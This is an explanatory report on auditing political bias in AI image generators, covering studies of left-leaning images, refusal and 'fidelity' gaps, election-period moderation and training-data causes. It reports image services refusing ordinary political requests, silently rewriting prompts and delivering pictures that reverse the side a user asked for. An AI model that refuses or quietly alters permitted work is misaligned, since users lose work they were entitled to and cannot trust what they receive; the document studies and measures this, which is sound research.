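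In another part of the same paper, Motoki and colleagues had ChatGPT answer Pew's quiz as an average American and compared its answers with those of real Americans. The real average was closer to the answers of left-wing Americans than to those of right-wing Americans, and ChatGPT's imitation was closer still. Across the quiz questions, a one-point rise in the average left-wing answer went with a rise of 0.45 points among all Americans and 0.75 points for ChatGPT. The image experiment has no such human comparison. A general picture that accurately reflected the public's views could also be closer to the left-wing picture, so the similarity scores alone can't show whether ChatGPT went further left than the public.

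The researchers made only one image per theme and perspective, which makes the result for any single theme unreliable. This matters less for the average across 19 themes, because chance differences between pictures increase the standard error and widen the interval. When the researchers repeated the quiz, some of ChatGPT's answers took about 100 rounds to settle around a stable average, and for a separate test they generated twenty essays per theme and perspective. The claim that military supremacy is an exception to the lean is based on three pictures, though the essays also support it.

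GPT-4V was the only judge that saw the pictures, and no human scored them. It came from the same company as the system that produced them. If GPT-4 treated left-wing ideas as the ordinary view when it wrote the prompts, GPT-4V might have done the same when it compared the results. Gemini's agreement on 16 of the 19 themes is some reassurance, but Gemini judged descriptions written by ChatGPT rather than the pictures themselves. The order of the pictures could also have affected the scores. The paper lists them as general, left-wing and right-wing, and if that order never changed, a judge that tended to favour earlier options would have raised the left-wing scores. The results on military supremacy show that this tendency did not decide every case.

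One of the three researchers, Motoki, declared that OpenAI had paid him less than $10,000 in 2023 for testing GPT-4V. The payment is unlikely to explain the results, because they are unflattering to OpenAI.

The experiment is decent evidence that in early 2024 the images ChatGPT produced to represent a general view resembled its images of a left-wing view more than its images of a right-wing one. It is much weaker evidence about the political stance of the images ordinary users received.

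### Six hundred memes

*AI-Generated Memes and Political Bias* (Venkitasamy, Miles and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study at Florida State University, used a more natural request, "Generate a meme about" followed by the name of an issue. The researchers collected 600 memes, 50 on each of four issues from each of three generators (ImgFlip, Recraft and Supermeme), and classified each as liberal, neutral or conservative. Classifying the memes by political orientation measures stance more directly than the similarity scores do.

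The liberal share was 74 percent for ImgFlip, 70 percent for Recraft and 55 percent for Supermeme. The share varied by issue from 90 percent on climate change to 49 percent on gun policy, with abortion and military spending in between.

How far chance could have moved these figures depends on the number of memes. For a share p among n independent pictures, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

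margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50 memes per generator on each issue, a liberal share of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Pooling each generator's 200 memes reduces the margin to about 6 points. The difference between ImgFlip and Recraft is therefore well within chance, while the difference between Recraft and Supermeme probably isn't. On ImgFlip, the liberal share was 50 points higher for memes about climate change and military spending than for memes about abortion. That difference is far too large to be sampling error, and a single score for ImgFlip would not show it.

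The true margins of error are probably wider, because the formula assumes that each meme is an independent draw. ImgFlip relied on meme templates, so two memes with the same template and nearly the same caption provide little more information than one. Venkitasamy and colleagues also don't report how often independent coders agreed, which matters because irony can reverse a meme's label.

A liberal share also means little without the conservative share. If 49 percent of the gun memes are liberal, the generators are close to balance with 45 percent conservative memes but lean heavily liberal with 5 percent.

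The figure for climate change raises a different problem. One meme that the researchers labelled liberal shows the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants with the claim "Climate change isn't real", followed by "says the guy sweating in December". The meme mocks people who deny climate change, for which the evidence is overwhelming, but it doesn't call for a carbon tax, a ban on petrol cars or any other policy.

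The meme still takes a side in the descriptive sense, because large groups of Americans disagree about climate change along party lines and it is easy to guess which party's supporters would share the joke. But accepting a scientific finding, promoting a policy and ridiculing opponents are different. If a study labels all three "liberal," readers can't tell whether the generator is partisan or merely accurate. Excluding climate change lowers the liberal share from 66 percent across all four issues to about 58 percent across the other three. Coders could record separately whether a meme makes a factual claim, supports a policy or insults a group.

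Much of the stance was also in the memes' text. Recraft's memes often stated a position explicitly, for example that military spending is a waste. Supermeme relied more on facial expressions and had the lowest share of memes coded as liberal. This may be because coders found faces harder to assign to a side, but three generators are too few to test this. An audit of implicit stance would need coders to label the pictures with the captions covered.

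### Twelve hundred news pictures

In a much larger audit, *Pixels of Prejudice*, Elhosary (2025) collected 1,200 images from DALL-E 3 in August 2024 on seven topics that newspapers illustrate, including migration, poverty, terrorism and the war in Gaza. Each topic began with five neutral prompts and five that specified a frame. For example, "an immigrant" would be a neutral prompt, while "an immigrant crossing borders illegally" would specify a frame.

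When the pictures looked stereotyped, Elhosary changed the prompt. For example, "poor person" produced four distressed Black men, so Elhosary asked for a "poor Western person" and then a "poor resilient Western person". Of the 300 prompts, 230 were follow-ups like these and only 35 were neutral.

Coders recorded the sex, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people in the images, whether they were active or passive, and whether the frame was positive, negative or neutral. Of the images coded for frame, 55 percent were negative, 25 percent positive and 20 percent neutral. Because so many of the images came from follow-up requests, these figures don't show how often an ordinary request produces a negative frame.

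The audit didn't measure political stance either. It counted frames as negative if they showed people as victims, helpless or vulnerable, but a picture of a helpless refugee could appear on a leaflet asking for more aid or in an article arguing that refugees will depend on the state.

Elhosary used the same wording for "Syrian refugee crisis" and "Ukrainian refugee crisis", changing only the nationality, which makes it much easier to identify what caused differences between the images. The Syrian version showed a dishevelled man holding his child in a dusty place, and the Ukrainian version showed a mother in a clean, orderly scene with few signs of suffering. Elhosary sees more sympathy for the Ukrainians. Another viewer might think the Syrian picture shows greater need for help, so coders would still have to judge which picture favours admitting refugees.

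Elhosary requested four images per prompt and found almost no variation within each set. The reported counts for sex, age, skin tone and framing are all multiples of four, as they would be if every image in a set received the same label. The 1,200 images therefore amount to about 300 independent observations. Men appeared in 74.6 percent of the images where the prompt didn't specify sex. Counting sets instead of images leaves that share unchanged but doubles its margin of error, from about 3 points to 6.

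Generated pictures of the war in Gaza depend heavily on the request. In Elhosary's pictures, Israeli forces had advanced weapons, Hamas figures were often masked, and civilians appeared as victims. Theodosiou, Papa and Markou (2026) studied 28 pictures of the Israel–Hamas war from the generators DALL-E and DeepAI. They mostly showed civilians, especially mothers and children, and left out the main political actors. Leaving out both sides' fighters avoids openly assigning blame, but viewers who already blame one side could still see a ruined street as an accusation. Neither study measured which side viewers thought the pictures favoured.

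### Party programmes as pictures

Motoki and colleagues' method depends on the generator's ability to draw different political perspectives. An experiment in the German city of Dortmund shows that this ability varies. In *Benefits and Limitations of Using GenAI for Political Education and Municipal Elections*, Fischer, Abdelrahim and Poitz (2025) tried to show voters what eight parties' programmes for the 2025 municipal election would mean for the city.

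Language models translated and summarised each programme, then listed five ways it might change the city's appearance. The image generator FLUX.1 drew five versions from only the words "Dortmund city, with additional" and this list. The team repeated the process with the parties' answers to an election questionnaire, which brought the total to 80 images.

The results for the parties were much alike. The descriptions for the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens all mentioned green infrastructure or more trees, and the pictures showed leafy streets in bright daylight. The pictures lacked some distinguishing details, such as the Greens' solar panels.

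The questionnaire made the parties look even more similar. All of them had approved or rejected the same proposals, and Fischer and colleagues suspect that the language model responded to the proposals and not to the parties' answers. A party that had rejected new cycle paths could then have received a picture of cycle paths, and the image would not reveal the mistake because pictures have no sign for "not".

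An earlier project, *bundestagswahl.ai*, used ChatGPT to illustrate the programmes for Germany's federal election, and the pictures differed greatly between parties. Fischer and colleagues suggest this may be because national programmes differ more from each other than local ones do, or because ChatGPT exaggerates each party's known characteristics instead of following its programme.

The second explanation would be a problem for Motoki and colleagues' results, because if ChatGPT exaggerates political sides, its left-wing and right-wing pictures are poor reference points for judging a general picture. The Dortmund experiment can't settle this because nobody coded the pictures for stance, and the team concluded that they looked alike from its own impression.

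### Newer generators

Generators have changed a great deal since DALL-E 3, but no one appears to have published a replication of Motoki and colleagues' experiment on a current one. Audits of newer generators have mostly measured who appears in the pictures. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) used four neutral prompts to make 3,200 photorealistic images with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, and measured gender and skin tone. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) includes requests for a Democrat or a Republican, but it examines what kind of person the generator draws, which need not reflect a position on an issue such as abortion.

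*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, the study of photographs, storyboards and comics mentioned earlier, is among the few to include generators from 2026. The commercial generators it tested produced stereotyped answers in 25.9 percent of photographs on average. The share was 9.6 points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. The share of biased images was 7.2 points higher with Korean prompts than with English ones.

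The study left out political orientation, one of five categories that the researchers excluded because they were hard to draw or available in only one language. The results don't measure political stance, but they show that an audit using only photographs could miss a bias that appears in other formats. A comic has to show why things happen. When a truck driver failed to help someone, the comics showed him as confused or incompetent, but when an optometrist failed to help, the reason shown was a busy schedule. A comic about unemployment would require a choice between similar explanations, which would have obvious political meaning.

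Two open generators, FLUX.1-Dev and SDXL, produced neutral images 93.6 percent of the time, largely because they followed the instructions poorly and often failed to draw the people or situation described. An audit that counted only biased images would have ranked them as the fairest.

Recent tests of chatbots' text answers are another reason not to apply the results from 2024 to current systems. *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, from The Decoder, reports that in a June 2026 *Washington Post* investigation, GPT-5.5 argued only the left-leaning side in 80 percent of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent. If image generators differ as much, a result for one company's product is weak evidence about another's.

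### Designing a sound audit

A better audit would begin with neutral prompts that people might actually write. An auditor could collect real requests for article illustrations, lesson slides and social media posts, as IssueBench does for written text. The audit needs several kinds of task because a system may do one and refuse another. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a chatbot may write a policy discussion but decline to write a short persuasive post. An image generator might likewise illustrate an article on abortion but refuse to make a poster, so the auditor should count refusals as results instead of replacing the refused requests.

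Researchers also have to check that prompts meant to be neutral don't favor a side. When Liao and colleagues tested vision-language models, two of the researchers independently reviewed all 190 questions. They removed leading phrases such as "What problems do you see" and loaded words such as "controversial", and replaced four questions. An image audit would benefit from a reviewer on each political side, who might notice that "gun safety" and "gun rights" are each one side's term for the issue.

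Neutral prompts measure the generator's default, but not whether it helps both sides equally well when asked. To test that, an auditor needs paired prompts that differ only in the side they support, such as requests for a poster for stricter gun laws and a poster against them. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a similar design for text. A language model compares the answers to a left-associated and a right-associated topic, scores the difference in treatment from 0 to 2, and records which side the treatment favours. Coders could do the same for posters by comparing how well they are drawn and how dignified the people in them look. Results from neutral and paired prompts can differ, because a generator might illustrate neutral articles evenly but give one side's campaigners noticeably uglier posters.

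The number of pictures matters less than how the auditor distributes them. Pictures from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so a common correction estimates how many independent pictures the sample is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of images, m is the number per prompt, and r measures how similar the labels are within a prompt. It is 0 if labels from the same prompt are no more alike than labels from different prompts, and 1 if images from the same prompt always get the same label. Elhosary's 1,200 images, with m = 4 and r close to 1, provide about as much information as 300 independent images.

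Suppose r is 0.3 and the auditor generates 200 pictures on gun policy. Ten prompts with 20 pictures each give about as much information as 30 independent pictures, while 100 prompts with two pictures each give about as much as 154. At a share of 50 percent, the margins of error are 18 and 8 points, respectively. Using many wordings is therefore the best way to estimate an overall lean. To find out what pictures one wording tends to produce, however, the auditor needs many pictures from that wording. Balestri made an average of 400 for each combination of prompt and generator. An auditor could start with a few pictures from each of many wordings, then choose a few common wordings and generate a hundred or more pictures from each.

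Coders should not know which generator made a picture, what the prompt was or what the auditor expects to find. They should see the pictures in random order, mixed with ordinary photographs and with pictures that the auditor made to favour each side. The auditor's pictures test whether coders can recognise a stance, which Lee and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt. If coders can't distinguish a picture made to support gun control from one made to oppose it, their failure to find a lean in pictures from neutral prompts is not evidence that there is none. Coders from both parties should label every picture, and the auditor should report each party's results separately and correct for known coder error.

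For each issue, the simplest result is the share of pictures that favour one side minus the share that favour the other. Suppose that 40 percent of the pictures support stricter gun laws, 25 percent oppose them and 35 percent take no side. The net lean is 15 points. With 200 independent pictures, its margin of error is

1.96 × √((0.40 + 0.25 − 0.15²) / 200) ≈ 0.11

so the true lean is probably between 4 and 26 points. An auditor who tests twenty issues should also expect about one to cross the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if the generator has no lean at all, so the rule for declaring a lean has to account for the number of issues.

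Whether 15 points is too much depends on the baseline. Measured against equal numbers for each side, the generator leans towards stricter gun laws. If the pictures that newspapers print with articles on gun policy have the same net lean, the generator has added nothing to it. Using public opinion as the baseline would give a different result again. The auditor should choose the baseline and publish it before generating any pictures, because otherwise the auditor could easily pick the one that makes the generator look fair or biased.

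Such an audit would not be especially expensive. With 200 pictures for each of five issues, and ten Democrats and ten Republicans labelling each picture, the auditor would need 20,000 sets of answers. At the 33 cents per set that Thomas and Kovashka paid crowdworkers, these would cost $6,600, although wages have risen since 2019. Most of the cost would recur whenever the company replaced the generator, because the new pictures would need new labels.

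## Refusals and altered requests in deployed services

An audit that examines only finished images misses every request that produced none. Suppose 100 users ask a service for a poster supporting stricter gun laws and another 100 ask for one opposing them. The service accurately fulfills all of the first group's requests, but it refuses half of the second group's and accurately fulfills the rest. Coders who judged the 150 posters would find that every one matched its request, and they would not learn about the 50 refusals. Motoki and colleagues could report that ChatGPT refused to make three right-wing images only because they had recorded their requests.

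A service can also accept a request but produce a different image from the one requested. A user who asks for a photograph may get a cartoon, a named politician may become an anonymous man in a suit, or a poster against a policy may become a poster for it. Counting error messages misses these changes because they don't produce any.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) shows that a count of refusals can miss most of an image generator's responses to political prompts. In OpenAI's service, a language model checks each request before it reaches the generator, and a separate monitor checks the text and images going into the generator and then the finished picture. OpenAI tested these safeguards with prompts designed to produce images that break its rules. In the political category, one of the release's two models produced a harmless picture for 90.4 percent of the prompts. The safeguards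 blocked 9.2 percent, and 0.35 percent led to a rule-breaking picture that would have reached the user.

Some of the harmless pictures may have appeared only because the prompt didn't work as its writer intended. But according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company also trained the previous version's "thinking mode" to turn rule-breaking requests into safe ones. Before any blocking, 6.7 percent of that mode's images broke the rules, compared with 22.0 percent in the standard mode. Neither document measures stance, and a picture can be safe by OpenAI's rules while favouring the side the user wanted to criticise.

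### The refusal gap and the fidelity gap

An auditor can measure both problems with matched requests, the paired prompts described earlier. For two sides, A and B:

refusal gap = A's refusal rate − B's refusal rate

fidelity gap = B's fidelity − A's fidelity

Fidelity is the share of delivered pictures that coders judge to support the side the user asked for. With the terms in this order, a positive number always means side A gets worse service.

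The table shows an invented result for 200 requests from each side of the gun debate.

| | Posters against stricter laws (A) | Posters for stricter laws (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 200 |
| Refused | 40 | 10 |
| Delivered | 160 | 190 |
| Support the requested side | 104 | 171 |
| Take no side | 40 | 17 |
| Support the other side | 16 | 2 |

The refusal rates are 20 and 5 percent, so the refusal gap is 15 points. Fidelity is 104 / 160, or 65 percent, for side A and 171 / 190, or 90 percent, for side B, so the fidelity gap is 25 points. The margin of error for a difference between two shares is

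margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

which gives about 6 points for the refusal gap and 9 for the fidelity gap, if the requests are independent of each other.

The share of users who got what they asked for is also worth calculating, because the other measures can improve without helping anyone. This share was 52 percent on side A (104 of 200) and 85.5 percent on side B (171 of 200). If the company changed its service to refuse the 56 side-A requests that it had been drawing wrongly, side A's fidelity would rise from 65 to 100 percent and the fidelity gap would turn in A's favour. However, side A's refusal rate would rise from 20 to 48 percent, and still only 104 users would get the poster they asked for. If the company instead altered requests that it had been refusing, the refusal gap would shrink, but no more users would get what they asked for.

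The cause of a refusal gap can't be inferred from the gap alone. Posters against stricter gun laws are more likely to include guns, so a violence filter might block more of them even if nobody at the company considered politics. This would serve users just as badly as deliberate political filtering, but the remedy would be different. The requests being compared must also be equally strong. A poster for banning all handguns, for example, takes a stronger position than one for keeping the current law. A refusal gap of zero can mean that the service refuses everyone, which raises the separate question of whether refusal is neutral.

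### Eighteen weeks of the 2024 campaign

The best evidence on refusals concerns politicians rather than issues. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) based their requests on headlines from 31 news sites of high and low quality, so that the requests would resemble real political talk. They sampled 25 headlines from May to July 2024 for each of eight politicians: Donald Trump, J.D. Vance, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden and four possible Democratic candidates for vice president (Tim Walz, Josh Shapiro, Mark Kelly and Andy Beshear). When a politician had too few headlines, they took some about the party's presidential candidate and swapped the name. They produced all 25 of Walz's headlines this way.

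GPT-4o turned each headline into two differently worded prompts for a photograph. Every week from 4 August to 30 November, the researchers sent the resulting 400 prompts to three platforms: OpenAI's DALL-E 3, a model from Stability AI, and StarryAI, a lesser-known art generator. Each platform received 7,200 prompts. OpenAI blocked 17.0 percent of them, Stability AI 14.8 percent and StarryAI none.

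OpenAI and Stability AI have similar totals, but their blocking rates followed very different patterns over time. OpenAI blocked between 15 and 20 percent in most weeks. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, two weeks before the election, when its rate jumped to about 64 percent, 85 times the previous week's rate. It kept blocking at the higher rate until two weeks after the election. The company never announced the change, according to Princeton SPIA's *Moderating Text-to-Image Content*, a summary from the researchers' own school. An auditor would have found Stability AI permissive in mid-October but strict a week or two later.

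After the jump, Stability AI blocked 96 percent of prompts about people on the two presidential tickets and 31.5 percent of those about the other politicians. Any partisan gap in refusals between the two tickets was at most 8 points. Each ticket supplied 100 prompts, so if the platform blocked every prompt about one ticket, it blocked 92 percent of those about the other.

OpenAI's rates for the two groups were almost identical, at 14.5 and 14 percent, though it blocked prompts about Biden more often than others. Greene and colleagues plot the rates for each politician over time but don't calculate a gap between the parties. Their design isn't suited to measuring one, because the prompts about Trump and Harris came from news about each politician, and a difference between the two could reflect what the headlines were about.

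Only three prompts failed in all 18 weeks, one at OpenAI and two at Stability AI. They described Harris staging a coup against Biden, Kelly's daughter removing posts about drugs and sex, and an accusation of sexism against Shapiro. All three are unflattering to Democrats, but this is weak evidence that the services protect one party. Democrats were the subject of 300 of the 400 prompts, so three prompts picked at random would all concern Democrats about 42 percent of the time. The researchers could test this more fairly by extending their name swaps across parties, with the same headline once about Harris and once about Trump.

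Refusals also varied from week to week. Of the prompts that OpenAI blocked at least once, it blocked about 82 percent in fewer than half of the weeks. If someone sends one request for each side and only one is refused, that is therefore weak evidence that the service treats the two sides differently.

OpenAI altered far more requests than it refused. Every prompt named a politician, but only 1 percent still did after OpenAI automatically rewrote them. A request for Walz campaigning across the country became a request for "a Caucasian male politician". Greene and colleagues measured how close the rewritten prompts were in meaning to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. The weekly average never fell below 0.92, even though almost all the names were gone. An auditor who measured fidelity with a general similarity score would miss such changes, so coders should check separately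 for the details that give a request its political meaning.

Companies' own counts are harder to use. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Rejected 250,000 Image Generation Requests of US Election Candidates* (2024) quotes OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT turned down 250,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Walz in the month before the election. Without the number of requests for each person, researchers cannot use this total to calculate refusal rates or compare rates between politicians.

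### German candidates and a protest

In the spring of 2024, the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch tested how Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 handled much less famous politicians. Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes 8,700 images of German candidates for the European Parliament from the main democratic parties. The team wrote four harmless prompts, such as a request to show the candidate giving a speech to a crowd, and sent them in English and German.

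Only 40 images were missing, less than half a percent of the total. Almost all of the requests for them were in German, and the team could not determine what triggered the refusals. An auditor working only in English would have missed nearly all of them. Midjourney also refused every prompt containing the word "Trump", regardless of which Trump the prompt meant.

As in the American study, alterations were more common than refusals. DALL-E replaced Hannah Neumann with "a blonde female politician", and it expanded a seven-word prompt about Martin Häusling into a paragraph describing him at dinner with two women and two men, each from a different ethnic background. That picture might please a candidate who campaigns on diversity, but one who campaigns against immigration might see it as mockery of the party's programme. Programmers could read the rewritten prompts, but users of the ordinary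 interface could not.

Other alterations depended on the candidate's name. Some names produced Turkish, Armenian or Thai flags, women in headscarves, or angry people who seemed close to violence. Prompts naming Alexandra Geese sometimes produced a goose. Kayser-Bril didn't count these cases or compare the parties, because assigning age, sex and race to the pictures would have been unreliable. But if one party nominated more people with such names, its candidates would get more of these pictures, and fidelity would differ between parties even though none of the prompts mentioned a party.

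By the following year, several companies were allowing more images of famous people. For CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image and video generators for pictures of fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, accepted all fifteen, and Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT accepted about half, including Vance, Harris and all the New York mayoral candidates. Google's Gemini had recently begun to allow realistic pictures of Trump, Biden and others. OpenAI's video app Sora showed only people who had opted in.

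The test covered only fifteen people, some of them not politicians, so it can't establish a partisan gap. Grok and Meta AI both accepted requests to draw the mayoral candidate Zohran Mamdani but produced someone who didn't look like him. He had become nationally known only that year, so the generators may have been trained on few pictures of him. If that was the reason, they would tend to draw newcomers of any party less accurately than politicians with decades of press photographs.

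### A campaign against clean energy

The studies of politicians measure whether a service will draw a given politician, not whether it will make a picture that supports them. The main evidence on pictures that favour the opposite side from the one requested is informal. The opinion article *OpenAI and Political Bias in Silicon Valley* (Leetaru, 2024) describes pictures that ChatGPT made with DALL-E in December 2023.

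ChatGPT promoted clean energy without difficulty, but when Leetaru asked for an image criticising clean energy for its challenges and complexities, it drew wind turbines bursting through thick pollution towards a brighter future. Its image for a campaign to promote continued fossil fuel use looked to Leetaru like an advertisement for the opposite. For a campaign to promote gun ownership, it drew a fenced-in classroom with militarised guards and an instructor whose finger was on the trigger.

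On other subjects, ChatGPT made images for both sides. It made one image promoting cheap fast fashion and another criticising it, and it drew an incumbent politician both as a great success and as a ruinous failure. It is therefore harder to attribute the energy pictures entirely to a general inability to make critical images.

Still, a few uncounted cases can show that something happens but not how often. Leetaru doesn't report how many pictures ChatGPT made for each request. If the service reversed the stance of 5 percent of such requests, a person who tried twenty times would have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one reversal. A reversal on the first attempt would be much stronger evidence that reversals are common, because at a 5 percent rate it would happen only one time in twenty. Leetaru was also the only judge of the pictures, and knew what each request had been.

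Misinterpreting requests could explain some of the failures. When asked to promote careers that don't require higher education, ChatGPT put a graduate in the centre of the picture, apparently because it drew what the request mentioned and missed the "don't". The same error would turn a request to criticise clean energy into an attractive picture of wind turbines. This explanation fits the gun ownership request less well, because that request contained nothing negative to miss.

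A matched request would help to separate the two explanations, but the article doesn't include one. If a request to criticise fossil fuels had produced a gleaming oil rig just as often, the fidelity gap would have been zero, and users on both sides could have complained that the tool was clumsy. The cases are a good reason to measure the fidelity gap in current services, but they don't provide an estimate of it, even for 2023.

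### From banned words to cartoons

Companies have changed their rules on political images so often that an audit needs to record which rules were in force. In 2023 Midjourney rejected any prompt containing the word "abortion". The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* describes a reporter's request for an image of the pills used in medication abortion, in the style of Matisse. Midjourney replied that the word "abortion" was banned, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 replied that the request might violate its content policy.

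The bans were meant to stop sexual and gory pictures, and they applied to everyone. But a supporter of abortion rights couldn't illustrate abortion pills, while an opponent could request a sleeping newborn without using the banned word. A word filter can therefore have a refusal gap without containing a political rule. Midjourney did produce one picture about abortion, showing a swollen belly with two conjoined baby heads, which the AI researcher Bill Howe thought could be construed as anti-abortion. David Holz, the company's founder, told The Intercept that he was testing a system that wouldn't rely on banned words.

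During the 2024 elections, the companies were more worried about false pictures of politicians. In January, OpenAI promised that DALL-E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. In March, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024) reported that Midjourney, Microsoft's Image Creator and ChatGPT Plus all had specific policies on election disinformation but failed to prevent misleading images of voters and ballots. The rules also differed by country. During the British general election, Cashell observed in *AI-generated images* that Midjourney blocked pictures of American presidential candidates but let users generate images of British party leaders.

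OpenAI loosened its refusals in March 2025, when it released a new image generator inside ChatGPT. Willison (2025) quotes Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, as saying that it was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm, and that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. According to the system card, which Willison also quotes, OpenAI stopped blocking pictures of adult public figures but let those who objected opt out. The Daily Cartoonist's *AI as Cartoonist's Assistant* reports that the company wanted to leave room for "satire and political commentary", and The Decoder adds that it was trying to avoid implicit bias in its filters.

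The opt-out list moves part of the decision from the company to the politicians. Jang acknowledged, in a post quoted by the technology site BGR, that news, satire and the interests of the person depicted can be hard to separate. If more politicians from one party opted out, the service would refuse more requests to caricature that party's politicians, and an auditor who didn't know who was on the list could mistake the difference for the company's bias.

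OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the American midterm elections, announces that requests for pictures of election interference now produce cartoons instead of realistic images. This is meant to keep people from mistaking the pictures for evidence while still allowing social commentary. OpenAI also prohibits "scaled campaign messaging", including images, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. That wording prohibits mass-producing posters for or against a gun measure on the ballot but seems to allow a single poster about gun laws. The page describes a test for political bias in ChatGPT's responses but doesn't mention one for its images.

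The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, found these cartoons in its own tests that month. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT consistently answered prompts about election fraud with illustrations, though earlier it had sometimes made realistic fakes. When asked to show someone tampering with mail ballots, the generator from Runway, a video company, drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. A count of refusals would include neither case. But Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company's generator, of the six retested, showed real safety improvements.

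Whether such alterations favour a side depends on which requests trigger them. In American politics, the right complains more about fraudulent ballots, and the left complains more about officials who keep eligible people from voting. A service that showed a stuffed ballot box as a cartoon and a blocked polling station as a photograph would make the left's complaint look more serious. OpenAI's rule covers both subjects, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether it affects them equally. Coders in such a test should record each picture's format as well as its stance, because a cartoon can fully support the requested side and still look less serious than a photograph.

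Results from outside tests can also differ greatly from a company's figures. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new generator made images conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. OpenAI's figure for rule-breaking political pictures was 0.35 percent. The two tests used different prompts, and an insulting, false picture of a candidate may not break OpenAI's rules. Refusal rates likewise depend on what an auditor asks for, so they can be compared across services or political sides only when the requests are equivalent.

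### Caricatures that users asked for

Most of the slanted political pictures online come from users who wanted them slanted. Cashell found that Midjourney users depicted Rishi Sunak more often than any other politician during the 2024 British election. After he announced the election in the rain, they showed him in front of a flooded Downing Street, and after he mentioned growing up without satellite television, they showed him crying in front of a blank screen. Some users portrayed Nigel Farage as a hero riding a lion in a Union Jack suit. Far-right accounts circulated a picture of Keir Starmer in a pink hijab.

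Americans did much the same. ABC News' *AI is helping shape the 2024 presidential race* describes a picture of Harris in communist dress and a video of Trump riding a cat while holding a rifle. Candidates have since taken up the practice, and Brumfiel (2026) reports in *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that many use AI to improve their own image and portray their opponents unfavourably.

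These pictures mainly reflect the user's stance. If nine in ten generated pictures of Sunak on social media made fun of him, that would likely be because he was prime minister, his campaign went badly, and people share jokes. The same generator would have drawn him on the lion if someone had asked. A collection of shared pictures also omits the requests that the service refused and the pictures that users threw away, perhaps because the generator had softened the joke.

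To find the generator's contribution, an auditor has to keep the request the same and change only the person. One set of prompts could ask for a plain portrait of each party leader, and another for a gently mocking cartoon of each. A sneer in one leader's portraits would come from the generator. If the cartoons gave one leader a slightly large nose and another a pig's snout, the prompts would explain the mockery but not the difference in harshness, which would come from the generator.

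## How a lean enters a generated image

A sneer that appears only in one party leader's portraits could come from the generator's training images and captions, later tuning, prompt rewriting or a filter. Anyone who wants to remove it has to know which, because better training data won't help if a chatbot adds the sneer when it rewrites the prompt.

Nearly all the research on these stages deals with the gender and race of the people in pictures, which software can count. Nobody appears to have traced a generator's stance on a contested issue to one stage. Researchers could use the same methods to do this, but the results for gender and race don't show how large a political effect would be.

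### Training images and captions

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the pairing of words and pictures in training data explains gender bias. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. The researchers used software to label the apparent gender of the people in these images. For each of many social roles, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they took the images that had the word in the caption and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They then had two early versions of the generator Stable Diffusion draw each role about 100 times.

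The share of women in the collection and the share in the generated pictures correlated at 0.80, so a straight-line prediction from the captions accounts for about 64 percent of the variation between roles. This is good evidence that the pairing of words and pictures matters, but it doesn't mean training data caused 64 percent of the bias. The correlation would have been just as high if the generator had drawn every role ten points more male than the collection. The two versions of the generator had also learned from parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to be similar.

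Some of the associations in LAION-400M are closer to politics. Among images with crime-related words in their captions, the share of people whom the software classed as Middle Eastern was about three times their share of the whole collection, and the share classed as Black was about one and a half times theirs. A generator that learned these pairings might put such people into an illustration about crime even if the prompt didn't call for them. But Girrbach and colleagues tested whether racial associations carry over from the data to the models, and their results were inconclusive.

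The most convincing test would be to train the same generator twice, on image collections that differ in only one respect. For immigration, one collection could keep the web's usual mix of pictures, and the other could contain equal numbers of pictures of border crossings and workplaces. This is expensive, but OpenAI did something similar in 2022 to find out the effects of its data filters.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two models trained with identical settings, one on unfiltered data and one on the same data with violent and sexual images removed. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14 percent and of "man" by only 6 percent. OpenAI suspected that the web shows women in sexualised contexts more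 often than men, that its filters were biased, or both.

The company corrected for this by making some of the remaining images count more in training:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

A classifier estimates the probability that an image came from the unfiltered dataset rather than the filtered one. An image with an 80 percent probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, so it counts four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1 percent of their original values. OpenAI made the filters less selective for the next version, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* says this reduced the bias against generating women.

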